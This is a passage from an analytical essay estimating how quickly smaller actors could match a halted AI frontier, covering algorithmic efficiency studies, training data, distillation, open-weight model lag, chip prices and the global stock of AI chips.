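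They also compared two whole designs. Before 2017, most language researchers used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. The Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly. Moving from an LSTM to a Transformer with all the tested improvements saved a factor of 7.9. The separate results multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

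For changes they could not test well, Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. These were a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the model processes each token), up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the gains they measured, these multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

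### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The 7.9-fold gain applies to an easy target. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from every result. An LSTM took 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning its size changes with the amount of training compute.

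The fitted curves have the form

*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, *A* is a constant and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The fits put α at 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives a saving that grows as *C*<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup>, or about *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, where *C* is now the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.4. Putting the older components back into the Transformer barely changed its exponent (0.089), so the improvements made since 2017 seem to save about the same proportion at any size.

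The other scale-dependent change was a corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any increase in compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule researchers call Chinchilla scaling. The older rule does little harm in runs of the size that Kaplan's group tested, but it wastes more and more compute as runs get larger.

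Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that size, moving from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the corrected rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. These multiply to about 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain when it is measured in logarithms, so that the multiplied gains can be added.

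The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the largest runs used around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Small errors in slope therefore change the total a lot. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the curves anchored to the measured results at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The slope for LSTMs is especially doubtful, because researchers spent years learning to train large Transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, adds that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

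There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows over the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but fairly weak evidence about how large it becomes at the frontier. The 88% figure also depends on the assumption that developers followed the 2020 rule and then the 2022 one, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

### What a small actor gets from a scale-dependent method

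Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new methods have helped large developers far more than small ones, measured by what each can do with its own budget. At a budget of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, they estimate that a decade of progress in methods may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they expect from a decade of Moore's law.

Matching a stopped frontier is a different task because the target stays fixed at a high level. Suppose the world had halted AI in the LSTM era, when the best model was trained on 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and somebody had then invented the Transformer. The fitted curves imply that an outsider could have matched that model with about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, over 300 times less. A hobbyist with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would have gained much less from the same invention and would still have been far from the frontier. A scale-dependent method therefore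 helps mid-sized actors who already have almost enough compute to reach the target, but does little for very small ones.

But everybody already uses the Transformer, including in today's frontier models, so switching to it saves a follower nothing. To match those models with less compute, a follower needs new methods, and most of those tested so far have produced only small savings.

The same problem affects how people measure progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before and otherwise unchanged. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the saving over those is a constant factor of 2. Some of the rapid progress in older estimates could come from developers scaling up a single good idea.

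### Byrnes's breakdown and the objections to it

Steven Byrnes drew heavily on Gundlach and colleagues for *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, so his essay is not independent support for their result. Its use is that it covers a wider range of changes and gives a rough size to some of them. He divides progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning method. Apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, he thinks these have probably saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
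- Methods that let a model handle long inputs without running out of memory. He considers them very important but can't put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular chips and clusters. These can save a lot compared with a careless first version, but they have a ceiling, since no chip can be more than fully busy.
- Better data, including the outputs of stronger models.
- Changes that add abilities instead of saving compute, such as training a model to reason at length or to work with images.

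A commenter on an early version objected that Gundlach's group had tested only six innovations. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers that publish their methods, use many others, including new ways of balancing work between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model and a training rule called Muon, which the commenter said gave a roughly twofold saving alone. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study stopped at mid-2023 and deliberately left these out. Byrnes then raised his guess for the core method from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10. He made this large revision within days, in response to comments, and he says that he wrote quickly and has no experience of training language models.

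The same commenter thought that Byrnes had overrated optimisation. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2024, so engineers were mostly working to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grew. Byrnes accepted this. A small developer avoids some of this work because it connects fewer chips.

Another commenter disagreed about where to put training for reasoning, arguing that it belongs with efficiency because a much smaller model trained this way can match a larger one without it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute, though these models cost much more to run. If that is right, the list of small improvements leaves out one of the largest savings of recent years, and DeepSeek has published a recipe for it.

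Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's leading language model of 2019. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on the original training. Karpathy spent $73, about 600 times less, to use one machine with eight H100 chips for three hours. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors are untested guesses, which he chose so that they multiply to 600. But nanochat does show that an individual can get the full saving at a low level of capability.

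The NanoGPT speedrun shows more clearly how much methods alone contribute. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. They all use the same collection of text, so nobody can win by finding better data. A commenter on Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* estimates the gain at a little over 10 times. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of a little over 3 times when they added what he considers basically the same changes to a 3-million-parameter model. He sees this difference as a sign that improvements help more in larger models.

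The speedrun measures training time, not the number of operations. One record came from updating standard software, which made training 9% faster without changing the learning method. The contest also includes Muon, which Gundlach's group did not test. Another commenter posted an analysis of the records, summarised by Google's Gemini chatbot, which found that gains per record shrank after about the twelfth. The records don't support a precise rate of improvement, but they do show that hobbyists can find useful methods on small models and publish them for anyone to use.

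### Better data

Better data may have contributed more to the savings than better methods. Beren Millidge's main example compares two model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs vastly better, and he attributes nearly all the difference to data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of mathematics, code and question-answering text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He expects Llama 2 would still do better on obscure old forum posts, but few people need that ability.

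Anson Ho makes a similar point in his survey for Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of tenfold a year would make it about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Ho concludes that data quality and scale dependence both matter, but doubts that either alone fully accounts for the measured rates. He also notes that capabilities rose during the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that rise, while scale-dependent methods can't easily do so.

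To settle the question, Millidge proposed combining old and new training methods with old and new data while holding compute fixed. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author did roughly this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models on combinations of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections, both dating from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because comparing losses would have been unfair when the training texts differed. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

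Using both together saved less than the 44 times you get by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. Patel and his co-author report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which comes to about 15 times over six years. They describe the two sources as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at one compute level. But 15 is the right figure for the combined saving.

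The low estimate for data from Gundlach and colleagues doesn't really contradict this, because they measured loss on a fixed collection of web text. Training on carefully chosen mathematics problems does little to improve that loss, even if it makes a model much better at mathematics. One of the co-authors, replying to readers of Millidge's essay, said that the study makes no claim about what drives capabilities more broadly.

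It is unclear how much of the gain from better data would carry over to frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so what they learn from matters a lot. Large models can absorb far more text of mixed quality, and developers who filter too strictly run out and have to repeat the same text many times. The Dwarkesh experiment may therefore overstate the savings from better data in a frontier-sized run. It also tested only different selections of public text, mostly from the same large archive of web pages, and selecting from a fixed stock can't keep producing gains forever. The experiment left out synthetic data (text written by models for training), which might extend the stock.

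A small actor can get the public training data for free, because researchers have already done the expensive filtering and a halt would not delete their collections from other people's disks. A small company can't afford the private data, but a rich government that lacks chips could, and a compute cap would not stop it from paying for it. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers. The money pays for doctors, scientists and programmers to write problems with worked answers, and for engineers to build imitation websites and software for training models.

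### Copying a model that exists

Distillation gives a poorer developer some of that expensive data second-hand. The procedure is simple:

1. The developer chooses a strong existing model, the teacher, and gives it a very large number of questions or tasks.
2. The developer saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. With access to the teacher's parameters, the developer can also save the probability of every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone.
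3. Where there is an automatic check, such as running a program to see if it works, the developer discards the answers that fail.
4. The developer trains another model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

Starting from an open-weight model is cheaper still. Its original developer has already paid for pre-training, so someone who downloads it can train it further on whatever skill it lacks. Shayne Longpre of MIT told Fast Company Middle East that this is one reason open-weight models have been getting closer to the frontier. Much of the progress now comes from work done after a model's release, such as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or giving the model more computing time per answer, and people other than the developer can do that work too.

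The only well-known measurement of how much training compute distillation saves is old. DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's measured performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. This figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, which is fair if the model being copied already exists. But BERT was a model for tasks such as classifying text, so the result is weak evidence of what distillation would save in copying a modern system that writes software.

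Recent models give an indirect idea of this. The figures below come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
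| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |

Within six months, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of its estimated compute, and scored slightly above Grok 4 with about one-eightieth of Grok 4's. The score ranges overlap, so these are near matches at best. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the saving came from copying. Better methods and data contributed too, and xAI may have used much more compute on Grok 4 than it needed.

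If a halt left existing models in use, people could still train a student model on the answers of an existing teacher model. The teacher has already been trained, so a compute cap would count only the student's training run, which could be far below the limit. A company that sells access to its model can try to block customers who collect answers in bulk. Developers can't block people who have downloaded an open-weight model this way, and recalling the model would require finding every copy.

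Under a halt, though, distillation might bring one large saving and then very little more. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that learning to distil makes small models much better once, after which they improve only as fast as their teachers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* defends a larger role for distillation, using an example in which Alice distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob later distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. Bob's smaller model may score just as well because he had a better teacher, so the size of model needed for a fixed score can keep falling. But this works only while somebody keeps building better teachers, so on either view a halt would remove one source of savings that followers have had until now.

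### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. The one-month difference between these averages is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

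The lag is somewhat longer in computer security. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. That is a shorter lag than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of results, has newer figures. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. A September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly gave a lag of about seven months. These results come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap has widened since July.

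The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the level of today's best models. The backward-looking lag implies that on the first day of a halt, anyone with suitable hardware could run a freely available model about as good as the frontier was four to seven months earlier. The forward-looking gap depends on the follower's compute and staff and on whether it can still learn from leading models, and a chart of past releases doesn't show it.

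The developers of these open-weight models were not small either. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has kept fairly close with much less compute, but it still took about 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train GLM-4.7. The lag behind the leading developers shows what well-equipped companies can achieve while short of chips, and small groups get these models only because those companies give them away.

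The models they give away are already useful for serious work and for cyberattacks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. In a test that Epoch AI published at the end of October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics processor trail the frontier by a year or less.

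### Where copying runs out

A student learns from its teacher's answers, so it has nothing to copy on tasks where the teacher fails. It can also do worse than its scores suggest on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026 as one of the strongest open-weight models, may be an example. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. It failed at the hardest stages of attacking Google Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. CAISI found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out.

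Moonshot's poor result in one field, computer security, is weak evidence about distillation because it has other possible explanations. Moonshot also had less compute than its American competitors, and they may have trained specifically for that field.

A developer with another source of correct answers can train a model to surpass its teacher. Reinforcement learning provides such a source where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. The model tries a problem many times, and the developer trains it on the successful attempts. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games against itself. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, expects these models to stay close to the frontier in coding because public code is plentiful and programs are easy to test. In other areas, it expects them to always be catching up as closed models become capable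 of new tasks.

A halt would end that pursuit by stopping the closed models from improving. A follower could then distil their existing capabilities and use reinforcement learning to go further in fields where results can be checked automatically. The reinforcement learning would require the follower's own compute, and nobody can say how much, because developers publish so little about how much they use.

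## Cheaper chips and the chips already in the world

Better methods and data reduce the number of operations a developer needs, and cheaper chips reduce the price of each one. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by roughly 30% to 50% a year, which makes the same computing about four to eight times cheaper over five years. Over the same period, better training methods and data would cut the compute needed by a factor of 100,000 if they keep improving tenfold a year, or by a factor of about 240 at the low estimate of threefold a year. Hardware therefore accounts for less of the fall in cost, but the number of chips in the world determines who could train a model at all.

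### What a dollar of hardware buys

Statistics on price-performance usually give speed per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, counts the calculations per second that a buyer gets for each inflation-adjusted dollar. Turning speed into a number of operations takes two more quantities:

operations per dollar = *s* · *u* · *T* / *p*

Here *s* is the chip's peak speed, *u* is the share of that speed a real training run achieves, *T* is the chip's working life in seconds and *p* is its price. Epoch AI put the average peak speed per dollar of chips sold at the end of 2025 at 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second. A bit-operation count multiplies each operation by the number of binary digits it works on, so this is about 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per second at 16 bits. With *u* at 40% and a life of four years, a dollar buys about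 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about GPT-4's size, would use up a little over $2 million worth of chip life. But finishing it in 100 days requires about $33 million worth of chips at once. A developer who can rent the chips, or sell them afterwards, avoids most of that cost.

Epoch AI also made the best recent estimate of growth in price-performance. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them. Price-performance rose by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

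Other figures are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 1.3 times a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also gives a historical rate of about 30%. The newer estimate covers only three years and one major change in chip generation. It also counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. A range of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year seems fair.

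The gains come almost entirely from faster chips, because the price of a chip has gone up. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, but it is about 200 times as fast in bit-operations. A small actor can therefore get more computing for its money every year and still find the newest chip harder to afford. By contrast, Pilz and colleagues cite a study in which the prices of Intel's ordinary processors fell by 42% a year between 2004 and 2013 while performance rose by 29%.

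Part of the extra speed comes from less precise arithmetic. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic rose by 36% a year. Circuits built for AI calculations and number formats with fewer digits brought further gains. Pilz and colleagues estimate that such specialisation improves price-performance by up to an extra factor of ten. Developers can't cut digits many times, because a number needs at least one and training becomes unstable well before that limit.

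Electricity adds little to the cost of training. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one for an hour costs 11 cents. Renting an H100 for an hour in mid-October 2026 cost $2.74 in actual transactions and $3.53 at advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

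### The shortage of 2026

Renting computing power became much more expensive in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, showing that rents since January had risen by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent. CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out chips, raised prices for the second time in three months, by 17% to 21% for Nvidia processors and about 41% for memory.

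Memory chips were scarce too, and ordinary server memory cost several times as much in spring 2026 as a year earlier. But the memory shortage can't be the main reason for all these increases. The memory in an A100 was bought years ago, so a shortage of new memory raises the A100's rent only by making new chips harder to get. Demand for computing explains at least part of the rise, but the available figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

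The price of renting computing power, which had been falling, rose in 2026. New chips did little to help. Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, which is a little over twice as fast, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The B200 therefore saves less than a fifth per operation, after more than two years of progress in chip design. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised rents over a longer period. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The chips on offer changed during that time, so these medians partly reflect a move to more powerful ones.

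Purchase prices are less clear. Epoch AI's series on chip purchases ends in 2025. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the chip rental company Spheron, found H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. Epoch AI's price for 2023 was $30,000, so buyers were paying about as much for this four-year-old design as they did in 2023.

A year of rising prices doesn't show that the long decline has ended. Price-performance was also nearly flat from early 2023 to mid-2024 before it rose sharply. Rental prices showed signs of easing by late November 2026, when SpaceX cut the rent of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. In the same article, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, warns that demand could weaken if governments put extreme restrictions on AI. A halt might have that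 effect, because if the largest developers stopped training, they would need fewer chips, and anyone outside the agreement could rent the spare ones for less.

### Short of money or short of permission

Cheaper chips help actors who are limited by money. Each year, $10 million buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as many operations as it did the year before.

Cheaper chips do not help an actor who obeys a legal limit counted in operations. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP permits the same training run whether a chip costs $30,000 or $300. Only better methods or data let that actor build a more capable model. If governments capped the number of chips instead, the computing power allowed under the cap would grow by about a third every year as new chips got faster, even without counting gains from lower-precision arithmetic. A cap in H100-equivalents avoids this because it counts each chip as the number of H100s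 with the same computing speed.

Counting operations leaves a smaller gap of its own, because it doesn't account for their precision. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can do the same number of operations on the same chips in as little as half the time.

As chips get cheaper, more people who are willing to break the law can afford the chips for a secret training run above the cap.

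### How much computing power exists

The flow of computing power is the amount added by new chips sold in a given period, and the stock is the combined computing power of all chips sold so far that still work. A ban on chip production would end the flow but would not reduce the stock.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The total stock had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. Around 16 million of these were probably running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if they take six months.

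These totals have sizeable margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to a common unit using their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, although this matters little while most of the stock is less than two years old.

If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents during 2025, about 13 million of those were sold that year. Sales growth of 2.5 times would add 33 million in 2026, bringing the stock to roughly 40 million by the end of September and 53 million by the end of the year. A total of this size is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which reports that Broadcom, the supplier of Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

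Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Of the computing power sold since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips that China made itself. This concentration helps a government that wants to stop most large-scale training quickly, because a handful of companies in one country could switch off most of the world's capacity.

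The remaining 29%, owned by everyone outside the five companies, came to almost 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, far more than one training run needs. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days, so a run of GPT-4's size takes around 2,900 H100s for that long. The 6 million would be enough for 2,000 such runs at the same time. Repeating Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would take about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, and few organisations outside the largest have that many.

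Much of that 29% belongs to big companies too. xAI had about 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and specialist cloud firms and Chinese companies own much of the rest. The share in small clusters is therefore well below 29%, but ownership figures don't show how far below. Small clusters matter because they can work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. A single site of that size could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months, and 29 sites could repeat Grok 4's in 100 days if they lost no time exchanging data over long distances, though in practice they would lose some.

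Some chips are also in places that official records don't show. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $26,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 115,000 H100s, or fewer if the money also paid for the servers around them.

These totals exclude consumer machines because Epoch AI leaves out gaming processors. Gaming cards are numerous and some are fast, but they are in separate homes with ordinary internet connections, which makes them hard to combine for training. For now, they matter more for running models that others have trained.

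### If production stopped

How long the existing stock would remain useful depends on how long chips last, which Epoch AI says is typically three to six years. But many owners retire working chips because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity. If factories stopped making chips, owners would keep the ones they had until they broke, and would repair what they could. Scarcity is already raising rents for the A100, an older chip. Three to six years is therefore probably too short an estimate for a world without new chips, although nobody has tested this by running such large numbers of AI chips for ten years.

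In the table, production stops at the end of 2026, when there are an estimated 53 million H100-equivalents. The 10% yearly failure rate is illustrative. In the comparison column, sales stay at their 2026 level and every chip is retired after six years.

| Years after the stop | Production continues at 2026 level (millions) | Production stops, 10% of chips fail each year (millions) | Production stops, every chip fails at six years (millions) |
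|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 1 | 86 | 48 | 53 |
| 5 | 200 | 31 | 33 |
| 10 | 200 | 18 | 0 |

After one year, hardly anything would have changed for someone who already owned chips. If sales had kept multiplying by 2.5 a year, the stock would have reached about 136 million, so the stop would have prevented nearly two-thirds of that computing power. But new buyers could only get chips from existing owners, and prices would probably jump. China, where export controls limit supply, offers a partial comparison. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites press reports that restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in price on the black market in the first half of 2026.

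After five years, the world would have around 30 million H100-equivalents, still more than at the end of 2025 but far fewer than if production had continued. The decline alone would not take away any group's ability to train a GPT-4-sized model, since that requires 2,900 chips, about one in 10,000 of those left.

The number of working chips left after ten years depends almost entirely on how they fail. If 10% were lost each year, 18 million would be left, about as many as in late 2025. If they all wore out at six years, none would be left. The outcome would more likely be between the two, with owners using parts from broken machines to keep others running, and the big data centres in better condition than the scattered clusters. Ten years would be the earliest point at which a production stop alone might prevent a small actor from doing large training runs.

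Stopping chip production would work much sooner if dangerous AI needed more computing than the existing stock can supply, the case in which Peter Barnett, Scher and Abecassis expect a delay of decades. But at 40% use, a stock of 53 million H100s would perform about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in a year, over 1,000 times what it took to train Grok 4. The practical limit is lower, because no government could realistically put every chip in the world to work on one model. Even so, if better methods cut the computing needed tenfold each year, a model would need only a thousandth as much after three years.

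### The price of running a model

Most of the computing that customers pay for is used to run existing models, not to train new ones. The price of running models has also fallen, by some measures far faster than the cost of training. AI companies charge by the token, and Epoch AI found that the price per token at an equal level of performance fell by more than a factor of 10 between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI puts the yearly fall at a factor of 9 to 900, depending on the level of performance chosen.

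These rates are much higher than the threefold yearly improvement in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which covers only open-weight models and excludes gains from cheaper hardware. Many companies compete to offer open-weight models, while the price of a closed model also includes its owner's profit margin. A closed model's price can therefore drop when a rival appears, even if the model runs no more efficiently.

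Price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. If the price per token falls tenfold but a newer model uses seven times as many tokens to produce an answer, as the newer of Scher's two Qwen models did, the price per answer falls by a factor of only 1.4. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores improve about half as fast when spending on running the models is held fixed as when it is allowed to rise.

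The choice of performance level explains much of the remaining spread. An ability that only one expensive model has today may appear in a small model within months, and converting that price drop to a yearly rate gives a very steep decline. The price of an easier ability, which cheap models have had for years, has less room to fall. While the price of a given ability falls, the cost of running the *best* available models has risen by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 18 a year, because they do much more work on each question.

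Chips are also getting better at running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing speed grew 2.6 times. Speed alone understates the gain because running a large model also depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how quickly chips can exchange data. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open-weight models. Supply may still not keep up, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster.

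Cheaper use of AI models matters less to a halt on training than cheaper training does. Most proposals leave existing models in service, so a lower price lets more people use abilities the agreement already permits. It doesn't produce a model more capable than the best ones at the time of the halt, whereas cheaper training adds developers whom enforcers have to find and restrain. A government might reasonably worry about millions of cheap agents for other reasons, such as fraud or cyberattacks, but a halt on training isn't designed to prevent those.

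Running models isn't completely separate from training them, because developers use existing models to train new ones. Distillation and reinforcement learning both use large numbers of a model's answers, so they get cheaper when running a model does. Models that can do useful AI research are a larger concern. If a halt left them in service without restricting that research, their owners could run a great many copies to search for better training methods.

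## How soon smaller actors would reach a stopped frontier

An actor with too little compute to match a stopped frontier can wait for better methods and data to reduce the compute required. The wait depends on how far short the actor is and how fast the requirement falls. Someone with sixteen H100 chips could match the largest known training run of 2025 after roughly three and a half years if the requirement falls tenfold a year, or after about seven years if it falls threefold a year.

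### The catch-up formula

Suppose the best model at the start of a halt took *F* operations to train, and an outside actor can manage *A* operations in one run. Let *r* be the yearly factor of catch-up progress. After *t* years the requirement is *F* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>. The actor can match the frontier once this has dropped to *A*, and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*F* / *A*) / ln *r*

This version suits an actor with a fixed set of chips or a fixed legal limit. An actor whose only limit is money also gains from cheaper hardware. If the frontier run cost *K* dollars, the actor has a budget of *B*, and price-performance improves by a factor *h* each year, then

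*t* = ln(*K* / *B*) / ln(*r* · *h*)

Both versions assume constant rates, and a halt might well slow them.

### What a frontier run takes

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Nobody seems to have published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

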